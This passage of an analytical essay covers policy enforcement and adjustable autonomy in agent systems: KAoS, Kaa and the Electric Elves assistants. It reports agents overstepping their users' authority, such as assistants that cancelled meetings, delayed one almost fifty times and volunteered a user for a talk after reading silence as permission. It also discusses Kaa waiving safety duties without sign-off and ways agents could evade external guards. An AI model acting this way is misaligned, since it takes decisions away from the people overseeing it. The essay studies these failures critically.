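Johnson and colleagues attribute the detour entirely to the policy infrastructure, since nobody changed the robots' programs. But a ban can only stop a robot at the boundary. The robots also needed a route around the area, and the 2006 account does not explain which component planned it. A robot that learns of a ban only when KAoS refuses a move could stop at the edge or keep trying to enter.

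### The case for a guard outside the agent

*Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) gives the main argument for enforcing policies from outside the agent, which is that even a buggy or malicious agent cannot exempt itself. By this reasoning, a policy that an agent enforces on itself, such as TRAC's permission requirements, is only advice, because the agent's own code determines whether it complies.

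External enforcement also separates an agent's skills from the limits on their use, so operators can restrict a badly performing robot immediately instead of waiting for a software update.

Johnson and colleagues cite an accident in which an unmanned aircraft received an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots. Its operators knew the speed restrictions for taxiing, but the aircraft had no information about them and obeyed. A guard with a speed policy could have blocked the command, and so could a limit in the aircraft's own software, if its developers had included one. The argument for KAoS is that the operators could have added the rule themselves, since they already knew it.

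This is a strong argument for limits on physical actions, where a mistake can be dangerous whatever the agent intended. It is less convincing for rules about goals, since an agent can adopt a goal without taking any action that KAoS can recognize.

### What still depends on the agent

An external guard can check only the descriptions it receives from other software. Each type of robot needs a translation layer between its instructions and the ontology, which Johnson and colleagues expected the robot's developers to write. Uszok and colleagues likewise make the developer of an enforcer responsible for understanding how the ontology defines each action. If the enforcer describes a rescue trip as an ordinary move, the guard will apply the rules for ordinary moves.

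KAoS therefore still requires someone to trust a programmer, but it reduces the amount of code they must trust. A thin translation layer is easier to inspect than everything a robot uses to make decisions.

How easily an agent can avoid the check depends on where the enforcer is. Uszok and colleagues consider mechanisms in the operating system or virtual machine the most powerful, because they can generally control any program running there, however it was written. On one agent platform, developers had to replace a reference in their agent's code to bring it under KAoS. Agents without this change typically got very limited permissions when they dealt with agents that KAoS governed. This gives developers a reason to make the change if their agents need to work with governed ones, but it would do little to restrain a robot that could cause harm on its own.

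In one later system, agents were free to disregard KAoS. In their bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Modelling MECA scenarios using Brahms and KAoS*, De Rijk, Senster and ten Thije (2009) connected KAoS to Brahms, a language for simulating how people and machines work together. They used another Mars scenario. An agent describes an action to KAoS, receives an answer about the policies that apply, and then chooses whether to comply. They write that "KAoS does not force agents to obey policies" and present this as a way to keep the agents autonomous. In one scenario, a rover drives into a crater because an astronaut overrides a safety policy.

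That statement does not fit the IHMC group's robots, whose moves KAoS could block. The difference is in how the developers connected the agents. A program that answers questions about policies can block an agent's actions only if there is an enforcer between the agent's decisions and its actions. Someone buying a system "with KAoS" would need to ask whether it has such an enforcer.

Enforcing duties also depends on the agent. KAoS can have a robot beep because beeping is a simple action the robot can perform on command. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider a duty to keep a crew safe, which no single agent can carry out directly. If an astronaut's spacesuit fails, for example, somebody has to plan how to bring the astronaut back to the habitat and provide care, and the work may have to be split among several agents.

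They treat this as a collective obligation, for which the whole team is responsible. Their policies govern matters such as who leads the team, how it allocates tasks and who coordinates the plan. KAoS can then check whether the team has met the obligation by its deadline. A plan is suitable if the ontology records that it achieves the required result in that situation. But the team still has to produce the plan and carry it out.

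### The cost of a late refusal

Even a reliable guard may intervene too late to be useful. Suppose the survey robot agrees to carry medical supplies to the village, collects them and drives for forty minutes before its guard stops it from crossing the damaged bridge. The guard has enforced the policy, but the supplies are on the wrong side of the river when another vehicle might have taken them by a different road. An agent that took the policy into account could have chosen that road or declined the task at the start.

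The Mars scenario contains a mild version of this problem. KAoS let the first robot accept the picture task and refused only the movement it required. Uszok and colleagues had acknowledged in 2003 that KAoS could not yet reason adequately about how a high-level action relates to the smaller actions that make it up. A system that could do this, and knew where the robot and the astronaut were, could have reported immediately that the robot could not help. The late refusal did little harm in the demonstration, but more work is wasted when an agent does more before reaching the forbidden step.

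Johnson and colleagues note that telling agents about policies in advance can help their planners produce more efficient plans, because the planners have fewer possibilities to search and avoid futile actions. With this policy disclosure, the guard still enforces policies from outside the agent and stops the robot if its planner makes a mistake.

### Dividing a rule between the policy and the robot

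Johnson and colleagues in the IHMC group describe external policies as a supplement to existing methods of robot control, not a replacement for a robot's own intelligence. Van Diggelen and colleagues use the beep rule to discuss how to divide the work between the policies and the robot, and compare three places where the rule could go.

A programmer could put the beep in the robot's code for moving, but other people might not know it was there, and nobody could add it without access to the code. Someone could instead redefine "move" in the ontology as beeping and then driving, but this would give a common word a strange meaning. The paper favors a policy because anyone using the system can view and edit it.

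They then replace "beep" with "warn". The policy now requires a warning, and the ontology lists beeping and flashing lights as ways to give one. The robot chooses between them according to its abilities and preferences, but it cannot skip the warning. The rule also covers robots that join later, and an operator doesn't need to know whether each one has a horn.

A similar division is riskier for goals. If a policy required approval for any trip that would interrupt the survey but let the robot decide which trips those were, the policy would again be only advisory.

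Storing policies in both a planner and a guard also means keeping two copies up to date. If only the planner's copy is out of date, the planner may propose a route that the guard blocks, which wastes time but does not break the rule. A guard with an outdated copy cannot enforce a new ban, so the ban then depends on the planner following it. It is therefore more important to update the guard's copy first.

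### Tests with people

The delay of about ten milliseconds is the only measurement that Johnson and colleagues report from 2006. Their demonstrations showed that KAoS could stop a real robot, trigger duties when a task failed and close an area during a run. They did not test whether one person could supervise four robots better with policies than with limits in the robots' code, and they give no figures for how many requests the supervisor received, how long the answers took or how often the supervisor approved something by mistake. They named quantitative measures of the benefits as their next step, but their 2008 account of the pier exercise contains none.

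De Rijk and colleagues built a touch-screen interface that let a person play one of the astronauts in their simulation. They left it to future research to compare the results with those of other experiments involving people. No controlled evaluation of KAoS with human operators seems to have followed.

The nearest later trial with professional operators used a different system. Kruijff-Korbayová, Racioppa and colleagues (2018), in *Persistent Expectation Management in Human-Robot Teaming (WP5)*, report on TRADR, a European project that developed robots for disaster response. Firefighters tested the system in 2017 in exercises at two training sites in Rotterdam. Rules called working agreements governed some of the communication and task allocation between people and robots.

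Each agreement specifies who owes a task to whom and under what conditions. When the conditions hold, the agent that owes the task must carry it out or add it as a goal. The agents themselves decide when an agreement applies and act on it, so TRADR resembles TRAC more than KAoS in this respect. Users could accept or change agreements during a mission.

The firefighters agreed that teams needed explicit agreements with their robots about communication and task allocation. Team leaders differed on what the agreements should contain, which supports letting people change them at run time. The exercises did not compare the two approaches, so this feedback cannot show whether external enforcement would have worked better.

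The exercises did reveal a problem that would affect either approach. TRADR was supposed to detect when tasks started and finished, but this failed during the November exercise, so the team had to update the records by hand. In one search, the team entered only 23 percent of the tasks and changes of status. The firefighters said updating the list took too much of their attention. A KAoS obligation that relied on the same records to detect a failed task would have missed many of the events meant to trigger it.

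## Kaa: software that changes policies while agents run

People could edit KAoS policies at any time, but someone with the authority to do so had to notice a problem and be free to act. A robot required to beep before moving might stand still with a broken beeper until someone stepped in. In 2004 and 2005 the IHMC group added Kaa (KAoS adjustable autonomy), a component that can change policies itself, within limits that people set.

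Bradshaw and colleagues expected Kaa to be needed when the team's current policies had led to poor performance or failure, or were likely to, and no competent and authorized person was available to decide. Availability is hard for software to judge because a supervisor may be at the controls but busy with another robot. In practice, the test is often whether the supervisor answers in time.

The group built Kaa quickly. In 2004 Jung and colleagues still hoped to finish the underlying decision model within months, and Bradshaw and colleagues reported an initial implementation that same year. *Kaa* (2005), which introduced the component, reports a demonstration in Navy-sponsored research on clearing mines.

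### From a failure to a policy change

Kaa works in four steps:

1. A failure or some other event triggers it. For example, a robot may be unable to carry out a duty, or a sensor may detect a fire.
2. Kaa builds an influence diagram, a graph of the decision it faces. The graph has nodes for the available choices, for uncertain facts that affect the outcome and for the value of each outcome, with arrows showing which of these depend on which.
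3. It calculates the expected utility of each possible adjustment and of leaving things alone.
4. If the best adjustment scores higher than leaving things alone, Kaa puts it into force.

A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is, and expected utility weights each outcome's number by its probability. For an adjustment a, given the evidence e that Kaa has about the situation,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, e) × U(o),

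where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Electric Elves used a similar calculation inside the agent, to decide when to hand control to a person. Kaa sits outside the agents it governs, like the rest of KAoS.

Kaa can use an influence diagram to evaluate sending a different robot, but it still needs the ontology to determine which robots have a working camera and which policies apply to them. Bradshaw and colleagues designed Kaa so that developers could replace the influence diagrams with another decision method. An organization that did not trust numerical utilities could use fixed rules instead.

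Kaa can do more than edit policies. Bradshaw and colleagues write that it can change permissions and obligations, give an agent new capabilities, or change the situation to open up new possibilities.

| Adjustment | Example from the relief operation (illustration) |
|---|---|
| Grant or withdraw a permission | Let one truck use a closed road |
| Add or waive an obligation | Excuse a robot from beeping |
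| Provide a capability | Send a robot a map that it lacks |
| Change the situation | Move a relay vehicle so that a truck regains radio contact |

The last of these can interrupt another agent's work. If the relay vehicle was surveying a road, Kaa postpones the survey to restore the truck's signal, which a supervisor who thinks of Kaa as a policy editor might not expect.

However, Kaa cannot give an agent motives. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that an agent decides to take the initiative through its own reasoning, and that policies can influence this decision but do not directly start it. Kaa could permit the survey robot to accept the village rescue, or oblige it to send an acceptance message, but neither Kaa nor the guard can check whether the robot has adopted the rescue as a goal.

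An adjustment can last for one event, for a fixed time, or until someone or something changes it again. An override that covers one event or ten minutes can expire without further instructions if the robot's guard stores the limit with the policy. An open-ended override needs a second message to cancel it, and a robot that has driven out of radio range will not receive that message.

### The broken beeper

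If a robot's beeper fails, the robot cannot give the required warning, so it stays where it is and its task is delayed. Kaa has to decide whether to suspend the duty to warn.

Suppose, for illustration, that the move adds 10 to utility and an injury subtracts 500. If p is the probability that moving without a warning hurts someone, suspending the duty has an expected utility of 10 − 500p, and leaving the robot where it is has a utility of 0.

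At a risk of 1 percent, suspending the duty scores 10 − 5 = 5, so Kaa suspends it. At 3 percent, suspending it scores 10 − 15 = −5, so Kaa keeps the duty. The two choices are equal at 2 percent.

The influence diagram can break the risk into parts. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone is near the robot's path, and a 10 percent chance that the robot would hit a person who had no warning. Multiplying these gives the 1 percent risk. If the area fills up and the chance that someone is nearby rises to 30 percent, the risk becomes 3 percent and Kaa's decision changes. A fixed rule about broken beepers would treat the empty yard and the crowded one alike, unless its author had distinguished them.

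Somebody still has to supply the second figure, which is how often an unannounced robot would hit a person nearby. A camera may show how many people are nearby, but a team that has never had an accident has little evidence for estimating how often the robot would hit one.

The result also depends on which options the diagram contains. Suppose flashing lights would halve the risk but carry a penalty of 1, and sending a robot with a working beeper would avoid the extra risk but carry a penalty of 4 for the delay.

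| Option | Score at 1% risk | Score at 3% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the duty in force | 0 | 0 |
| Suspend the duty | 5 | −5 |
| Accept flashing lights instead | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Send the other robot | 6 | 6 |

Kaa would now choose the lights if the risk were 1 percent and the other robot if it were 3 percent. It would suspend the duty without a substitute only if the risk were below 0.4 percent. If a developer left out the last two rows, Kaa would drop the warning altogether at 1 percent, and nothing in its calculation would show that a safer choice existed.

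The length of the suspension also matters. If Kaa suspends the duty for a single move, it has to recalculate before the next one and can detect that people have arrived. An open-ended suspension could remain in force after an empty yard becomes crowded. Even if conditions don't change, 20 unannounced moves, each with a 1 percent chance of injury, carry about an 18 percent chance of at least one injury. Each move still has positive expected utility, which is a reason to continue, but a supervisor who would accept the first move might well object to the series.

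### When the supervisor does not answer

The Navy scenario required a person's approval before the network software could take a robot off its search to restore lost communications. Kaa gave the group a way to handle a supervisor who did not reply. A proposed move went through this sequence:

1. The network software tried to move a robot, and KAoS refused because the move lacked approval.
2. The refusal went to a classifier, a component that sorts such events so that the right party can deal with them.
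3. The classifier's output led to a request to the supervisor, who could approve the move or turn it down.
4. If the supervisor had not answered when the time limit ran out, the request went to Kaa.

When nobody answers a request in Kaa, software makes the decision and may approve the move. TRAC had no fallback for an unanswered request, and in the two-part KAoS rule about rescue tasks, silence had the same effect as refusal.

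This suits the relay case, where the supervisor may be unreachable because communications are down, and treating silence as refusal would leave the network broken. But if Kaa runs elsewhere, a robot that has lost contact cannot receive a new permission from it either.

The length of the time limit largely determines whether the supervisor or Kaa makes the decisions. Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to assess a request, the limit is 45 seconds, and three requests arrive together. The supervisor can answer two in time, but the third goes to Kaa even if the supervisor works without a pause. Kaa would therefore decide more requests when the operation was busiest. A longer limit would leave more decisions to the supervisor but keep robots waiting longer.

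The policy also needs a rule for late answers. If Kaa approves a move after 45 seconds and the supervisor refuses it at 50, the robot is already on its way. Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether to call the robot back in such cases.

Asking the supervisor first was only one arrangement. A policy author could choose among four:

| Order | What happens to a request |
|---|---|
| Person only | The agent waits for the supervisor |
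| Kaa only | Kaa decides without interrupting anyone |
| Person, then Kaa | Kaa decides if the supervisor does not answer in time |
| Kaa, then person | The supervisor decides what Kaa cannot settle |

The choice matters a great deal when a robot has to get help with an object it cannot classify confidently. Johnson and colleagues note that the required confidence could vary with the environment, so the robot might have to ask more often in cluttered water than over clean sand.

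If only a person may help, the robot waits beside the object until the supervisor has looked at it. If Kaa takes the request first, the supervisor is interrupted less but may never see a case that Kaa settled wrongly. Kaa also has no obvious way of recognizing an object that the robot could not. It can still deal with the uncertainty, for instance by sending a second robot with a different sensor or letting the first one rely on its best guess.

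The cautious option in this case is to treat the object as a mine until somebody identifies it. That may require a detour, but software doesn't have to replace the supervisor's judgement. The relay decision has no cautious option, because moving the robot leaves a gap in the search and keeping it there leaves the network down. So the argument for letting Kaa answer after a timeout is much stronger for the relay than for the object.

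### A fire and a threat level

The group also tried Kaa in a project on transportation security robots. An operator could ban robots from an area, but the ban was supposed to have an exception for emergencies. When Kaa detected a fire inside the area, it overrode the ban for robots that could help. Johnson and colleagues describe this as a one-time override, so the ban remained in force for other situations.

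An administrator could have written much of this in advance, as a ban on entering the area unless there was a fire and the robot could help fight it. KAoS policies can include context, and Johnson and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that is higher in an emergency. Kaa contributed by monitoring the situation and determining that there was an emergency. It would add more in a case that nobody had foreseen, but the designers had the fire exception in mind from the start.

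The override lifted the entry ban for a capable robot during the fire, but it did not limit the robot to fighting the fire or give it that goal. The operators would need an obligation or an assigned task to give the robot the goal. If "one time" means one entry, a robot that leaves to fetch a second extinguisher needs another override.

The project's other use of Kaa was simpler. People prepared a set of policies for each of the threat levels that the US government published, and Kaa changed the robots' permissions as the level moved from green to yellow to red. Kaa did not have to estimate utilities, because it only had to select the set that people had prepared for the current level.

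The threat-level arrangement is easier to defend than the fire override because an administrator can check each set for conflicts beforehand. But the signal is crude. A national threat level may rise because of events far from the station where the robots work, and the robots' permissions would change anyway.

Both uses make the trigger worth protecting. Anyone who could fake a fire could open a restricted area to the robots, which would matter if the area was closed for security and the intruder controlled one of the robots. A person at the screen might ask why no smoke was visible, but Kaa would check for smoke only if someone had built that check into its model.

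### Policies for the policy-changer

Kaa was also subject to policy. Jung and colleagues had already divided KAoS actions into ordinary actions and policy actions, which are operations of the KAoS services themselves. KAoS could therefore reason about policy changes in the same way that it reasoned about driving or sending messages, without a special system of "metapolicies". An administrator could, for example, forbid Kaa to waive any duty that involves explosives.

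KAoS's ranking of policies by priority offers another possible limit. If Kaa suspended the duty to beep by adding a waiver, the waiver would take effect only if it outranked the duty. An administrator who restricted Kaa to priorities of 5 and below could protect essential safety rules by giving them a priority of 6. (This is an inference from the ranking scheme, not a documented feature of Kaa.)

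Such limits could be worthless if Kaa were able to change them. At least one policy has to prevent Kaa from changing the rules about Kaa, including that policy itself. Final authority then rests with the people who administer KAoS, which avoids an endless chain of policy-changers, each needing another above it.

But it does not settle who chooses the utilities. Suppose somebody lowers the penalty for an injury from 500 to 300. At a 3 percent risk of injury, suspending the duty now scores 10 − 9 = 1 instead of −5, so Kaa waives a warning it would previously have kept. Nobody has edited a policy, and a check for conflicts between policies would find none.

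Jung and colleagues allowed a policy to include its rationale, which could help whoever sets the numbers. If a robot must beep to protect visitors, the calculation should include the harm of an injury and perhaps also the fright a silent robot could cause. Turning a rationale into numbers still requires judgement. The operator who wants the task done and the person standing near the robot may judge differently, and probably only one of them will be consulted.

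Johnson and colleagues note that actors can also voluntarily bind each other to a set of policies for as long as an agreement lasts. If two teams have agreed that their robots will warn each other's workers, a Kaa that serves one team could waive a protection the other team relies on. A sensible limit would let Kaa waive only rules that its own operators could have waived.

### The cost in predictability

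Automatic adjustment can make robots less predictable, which is a serious problem by the designers' own standards. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that people can plan their part of a closely shared activity only if they can accurately predict what the others will do, and they recommend policies partly because explicit limits make agents more predictable. For example, someone who has learned that robots always beep will step into a corridor after hearing nothing, so if Kaa has suspended the rule, that person is worse off than someone who never knew about it.

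Telling people about each change would reduce the problem. The same paper describes teams that maintain their shared knowledge by telling members about changes they may have missed, and policies that can require such notices. But a notice has to reach the person in the corridor as well as the operator, and reading it takes attention. Bradshaw and colleagues compare automated help to a five-year-old's help with the dishes, where the adult washes less but has to monitor the child. A supervisor with Kaa may likewise edit fewer policies but spend the time saved checking Kaa's edits.

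Kaa's designers left metrics to future work. One useful metric would be how often a supervisor, shown the same situation afterwards, would have made the same change as Kaa. Another would be the time saved, since Kaa would have little purpose if it made the same changes as a supervisor but no sooner.

Several members of the group later became more doubtful about the general approach. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) looked back on their extensive work on adjustable autonomy and wrote that the main challenge was identifying what to adjust and when. They added that it is hard to predict how a change will affect the whole system in a given situation.

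For example, moving one robot to act as a relay restores the network, but the other three may have planned their searches assuming that robot would cover its lane. One of them now has to cover it instead, which may leave another gap. Johnson and colleagues describe dependencies that cascade like this and recommend designing for them from the start. An influence diagram could include the later effects, but only if its builder knew how the robots' tasks depended on each other.

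### Whether a waivable rule still requires sign-off

If Kaa approves the relay move after a timeout, the supervisor has not approved it. The rule then guarantees only a chance to object within the time limit, which is weaker protection than requiring the supervisor's approval.

The supervisor arguably gave approval in advance by accepting the policy that sends unanswered requests to Kaa. This is plausible if the supervisor chose the time limit, knows roughly how Kaa weighs a gap in the search against a broken network, and expects it to handle only moves of this kind, but much less so if a developer set the utilities years earlier and the supervisor inherited them.

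The answer also depends on why the rule exists. If it is meant to keep the supervisor from being alarmed when a robot leaves its search, a prompt notice from Kaa may work almost as well. But if it exists because the supervisor has information that Kaa's calculation leaves out, such as a change in the landing time, Kaa's approval is no substitute.

The relay move also changes the robot's task, so Kaa can end up approving a goal change that no person has approved. A policy author who wanted to keep that decision with the supervisor could choose the person-only order and accept that the network might stay down. As a compromise, Kaa could approve only moves that are easy to undo after a timeout, such as sending a robot that can be back in its lane within five minutes, and the supervisor could still recall it.

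## Electric Elves: human limits on an agent that decides when to ask

The central problem in Electric Elves was that users often left questions unanswered. TRAC made no provision for a supervisor who didn't answer, and Kaa took over only after a time limit ran out. From 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute gave members of their own group personal assistant programs that handled meetings, presentations and lunch orders. In the version that lasted, the assistants had no general rule for when they needed approval. Each assistant estimated the results of asking its user, waiting, postponing the meeting or deciding alone, and chose the sequence of actions with the best expected result. Users could rule out some of these options, and those limits are the closest thing in Electric Elves to a policy.

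The group called each assistant Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. A Friday had to work out whether its user would get to a meeting on time, whether the user was willing to take on an open role such as giving a talk, when to close the auction that filled such a role, and what to order for lunch. Several of these decisions could change goals on the user's behalf. Friday adopted a task when it volunteered the user for a talk, postponed one when it delayed a meeting, and abandoned one when it cancelled a meeting. The designers had coded each of these as an explicit choice, so a limit could refer to it directly.

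### Learning from users when to ask

At first the group tried to learn each user's approval rules from examples. When a Friday noticed a problem, such as a user running late, it suggested a remedy in a dialogue box. The user could also tick whether the Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. In *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000) describe how the program C4.5 turned the answers into two decision trees, or branching series of tests. One tree predicted the remedy from eleven attributes, including the user's location and the number of attendees. The other used twelve attributes to predict whether the user would want to be asked.

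Five people tried this for two weeks. One user's Friday stopped making mistakes after ten meetings, and that user let it decide everything. Another user chose a different remedy for nearly every meeting, so Friday's predictions kept failing and the user gave it no autonomy. These results come from only 20 decisions for one person and 10 for the other, but *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a similar reaction to mistakes. Its participants trained an imaginary assistant to share their data, and fewer were willing to have permissions enforced automatically when the assistant made mistakes.

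Longer use exposed a worse problem. A Friday that had learned to ask would wait indefinitely for the answer while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The group therefore added a time limit. After five minutes without a reply, Friday acted alone. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, list some of what happened when this version ran around the clock:

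- Tambe's Friday cancelled his meeting with the division director.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

Friday mishandled the director's meeting because it had generalized too far from its examples. A user who tells an assistant not to ask in "situations like this" approves a class of decisions in advance, but the decision tree determines which decisions belong to that class, and the user never sees the criteria. A person writing a TRAC rule at least has to specify what the rule covers.

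The time limit made things worse because it let the agent take silence as permission, whatever was at stake. Five minutes without a reply may justify delaying a meeting by 15 minutes, but it hardly justifies cancelling it. Each of the 50 delays correctly followed a learned rule, but the rule did not take the other delays into account.

### Planning what to do if nobody answers

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single hand-over with what they called a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent follows until somebody makes the decision. In their notation, H means the agent hands the decision to the human user, A means the agent decides, and D means it changes the arrangements with the rest of the team to allow more time, for instance by postponing the meeting. A number in brackets gives the maximum wait in minutes.

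The version that cancelled the weekly meeting was following H(5)A, which means it asked the user, waited up to five minutes, then decided for itself. It used this strategy whenever it had learned to ask. A version of Friday with more options could follow H(5)DH(5)A, which postpones the meeting and asks the user again before deciding.

To compare strategies, the agent calculates the expected utility of each one. For asking, waiting until time T and then deciding, the formula is

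EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] × [Q_A(T) − W(T)].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(t) | The probability density of a reply at time t after the question |
| Q_H(t), Q_A(t) | The expected quality of a decision by the user or by the agent at time t, counting both the chance of a mistake and its cost |
| W(t) | What it has cost the team to have no decision by time t |
| T | The time at which the agent takes the decision back |

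The first term covers the cases where the user replies in time, and the second covers the rest. A postponement adds a fixed penalty and subtracts some number of minutes from the time used to compute W.

Suppose a meeting starts in five minutes and Friday cannot tell whether its user will make it. (The utilities here are invented.) Her own decision is worth 40 and Friday's guess is worth 15. Each minute without a decision costs the team 1 before the meeting is due to start and 10 afterwards, when people are sitting in the room. She is at her workstation, where Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes. If she is equally likely to reply at any moment, given that she has not done so yet, the chance of a reply within five minutes is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.632. The average wait, cut off at five minutes, is 5 × 0.632, or about 3.2 minutes. For H(5)A,

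EU ≈ 0.632 × 40 + 0.368 × 15 − 3.2 × 1 ≈ 27.6.

Now assume Friday can also postpone the meeting by five minutes, with a penalty of 4. If she has not replied within the first five minutes, postponing and asking again is worth 27.6 − 4 = 23.6 from then on, which is 8.6 more than the 15 Friday gets by deciding. She fails to reply in about 37 percent of cases, so the option to postpone adds 0.368 × 8.6, or about 3.2.

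| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| A: decide immediately | 15 |
| H: ask and wait indefinitely | 18.4 |
| H(5)A: ask, then decide | 27.6 |
| H(5)DH(5)A: ask, postpone, ask again, then decide | 30.8 |

If she has left the building and has only her Palm handheld, the average response time is an hour. The chance of a reply within five minutes drops to 8 percent and H(5)A is worth only 12.2, so Friday should decide alone. A TRAC permission requirement would have made Friday ask in both places, unless the requirement's author had added a condition about her location. The calculation gives the agent the most freedom when its user is hardest to reach. That is sensible for a short delay but alarming for a cancellation, and the formula distinguishes the two only through the value of Q_A.

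Whether an agent should take a decision back depends on how the cost of waiting grows. If waiting cost 1 per minute throughout, H would be worth 40 − 5 = 35, more than any strategy in the table. More generally, Scerri and colleagues show that an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the user indefinitely if the cost of waiting does not accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant. But when they tested random configurations with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and exponentially rising wait costs, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70 percent of cases.

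### Keeping up with a user who moves around

A strategy chosen at nine o'clock may be wrong by ten if the user has gone out. The group therefore modelled each meeting as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards. Solving it gives the best action for every state. The model for a meeting had 2,800 states, based on factors such as the time left, the user's location and any reply.

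The rewards reflected the value of the meeting, the user's value to it, and penalties for making people wait, rescheduling and contacting the user. The designers also built one prohibition into the rewards by giving a fourth delay of the same meeting an infinite penalty.

Adjusting penalties is an unreliable way to make an agent ask more often, because raising a penalty can make it ask less. When the group raised the penalty for rescheduling, the number of states in which Friday would ask rose at first, then fell. If the penalty was low, mistakes did little harm and Friday could decide alone. If it was very high, not rescheduling was clearly the better choice, so Friday again had little reason to ask.

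### Forbidden and required states and actions

Some users wanted to be sure that certain decisions would come to them. The group gave them a tool for entering constraints, which Friday's planner had to satisfy regardless of the rewards. A constraint can forbid or require a state, or an action in a state. It sets a condition on the probability that an agent following its plan will ever reach that state or take that action there.

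| Constraint | Condition on the plan | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state s | Pr(reach s) = 0 | The meeting is at noon |
| Forbidden action a in s | Pr(reach s and do a there) = 0 | Friday announces on its own, five minutes before the meeting, that its user will not attend |
| Required state s | Pr(reach s) = 1 | The other attendees know whether the user is coming (illustration) |
| Required action a in s | Pr(reach s and do a there) = 1 | Friday asks its user an hour before the meeting (illustration) |

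Some users forbade noon meetings to protect their lunch. This stopped the Friday agent from delaying an 11:45 meeting by 15 minutes, although the constraint did not refer to delays.

Users could require Friday to ask by banning it from acting autonomously. They did this by entering the condition "action ≠ ask" for chosen states, which forbade every action except asking. In a state where Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting, or announce that its user was or wasn't coming, the ban left only the first option. One such constraint applied five minutes before a meeting if the other attendees had already received information about the user's attendance.

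If a ban covers delays and announcements but not waiting, Friday can comply by doing nothing until the situation changes. The ban also applies only in the states it names. If it applies five minutes before the meeting but not four, Friday can ask, get no reply and decide by itself a minute later. To get the equivalent of TRAC's sign-off, the user has to extend the ban to every later state in which she still has not answered. She should let Friday wait in those states, because otherwise it can only ask her again. When she replies, she chooses the action herself, as in a TRAC consultation, rather than just approving or refusing a proposal.

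A required action commits the agent to reaching a state as well as to acting in it, so requiring Friday to ask is less simple than it seems. If the user required Friday to ask when she is in her office five minutes before the meeting, it would need a plan guaranteeing that she will be there, which it cannot arrange. Forbidding the alternatives to asking gives the conditional rule she probably wanted, that Friday asks if she is there at that time. KAoS can express such a rule directly because its obligations have triggers.

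Constraints on one state can also rule out actions in earlier ones. If the agent has no permitted action in a state, it has to avoid that state and any earlier action that might lead there. Suppose a user sets two constraints for when she is away from the department: Friday may do nothing except ask her, and it may not contact her. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they leave Friday no permitted action if she is away and the decision is still open. Friday cannot stop her from leaving, so it has to decide before she goes, perhaps long before anyone knows whether she will be late.

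Looking ahead this way avoids the late refusals possible in KAoS. But the constraints operate inside the agent's planner, so, as with TRAC, nothing outside the agent would stop a Friday with a faulty planner from violating them.

### What the proofs guarantee

To plan under constraints, the agent gives each state a value with three parts, ⟨F, N, U⟩. F is true if the plan has any chance of breaking a ban from that state onward, N is the set of requirements the plan is certain to meet, and U is the expected utility. The agent compares plans by F first, then by N, and uses U only to break ties. A plan that might break a ban therefore never ranks above one that can't, however high its utility. Kaa, by contrast, could waive a duty if doing so scored better and its own limits allowed it.

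Scerri and colleagues prove two theorems about the resulting plan:

1. An agent that follows the plan from a given state has zero probability of breaking a ban if and only if F is false there.
2. It meets every requirement with probability one if and only if N contains all of them.

The proof of the first sorts states by the fewest steps in which the agent could break a ban. States where it breaks one immediately have F true from the start. F becomes true in the next round of the calculation for states one step away from these, and so on outward. If no violation is reachable from a state, none of its successors is ever marked true, so its own F stays false. The proof of the second, which the paper only sketches, uses the largest number of steps before the agent meets a requirement. If the agent could loop indefinitely first, the algorithm counts the requirement as unmet, even if the agent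 would almost surely meet it eventually.

The theorems do not guarantee that an acceptable plan exists. If a ban and a requirement conflict, the ban takes precedence by default. The agent can use F and N to detect the conflict and tell the user.

The guarantee that Friday will keep to the bans holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, because F depends on which states can follow which, not on how likely each one is. If the designers think that a user replies within five minutes 60 percent of the time and the true figure is 20 percent, Friday will choose poor strategies but still keep to the bans. The guarantee fails if the model leaves out something that can happen, or if Friday is wrong about its current state, for example because a GPS receiver puts the user in the wrong building.

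To measure the effect of constraints, the group pooled the ten distinct ones its users had supplied and applied them to a version of the meeting model with 2,760 states. The constraints eliminated 1,180 states and cut the average number of permitted actions in the rest from 3.3 to 2.5. The number of possible strategies fell to roughly the square root of what it had been. Planning took 28 percent less time, and 53 percent less in an enlarged model with 4,400 states. A great many strategies remained, however, and no single user was able or willing to supply as many as ten constraints, so the MDP still had to make most of the choices.

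### Seven months of meetings

Ten people in the research group used the MDP version heavily between June and December 2000. Five to ten Fridays were usually running, day and night. They located their users through workstations and through GPS devices attached to Palm handhelds, and contacted them on screen, on the handhelds or by mobile phone.

The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, ranging from fewer than 20 to more than 250 per user. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed, including regular meetings cancelled because of travel or similar reasons, and Friday made at least half of these delays without asking. Its strategies often began with two postponements before it asked the user anything, because postponing gave the uncertainty time to clear. In the terms used for TRAC and KAoS, Friday routinely postponed tasks without sign-off, and its users mostly accepted this.

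The group used auctions to assign talks at its research meetings. Agents decided five of the seven auctions that Scerri and colleagues list. People decided the other two, both in unusual circumstances, such as having a first-time visitor. In one of the five that agents decided, the winning bid listed the speaker as willing but not capable.

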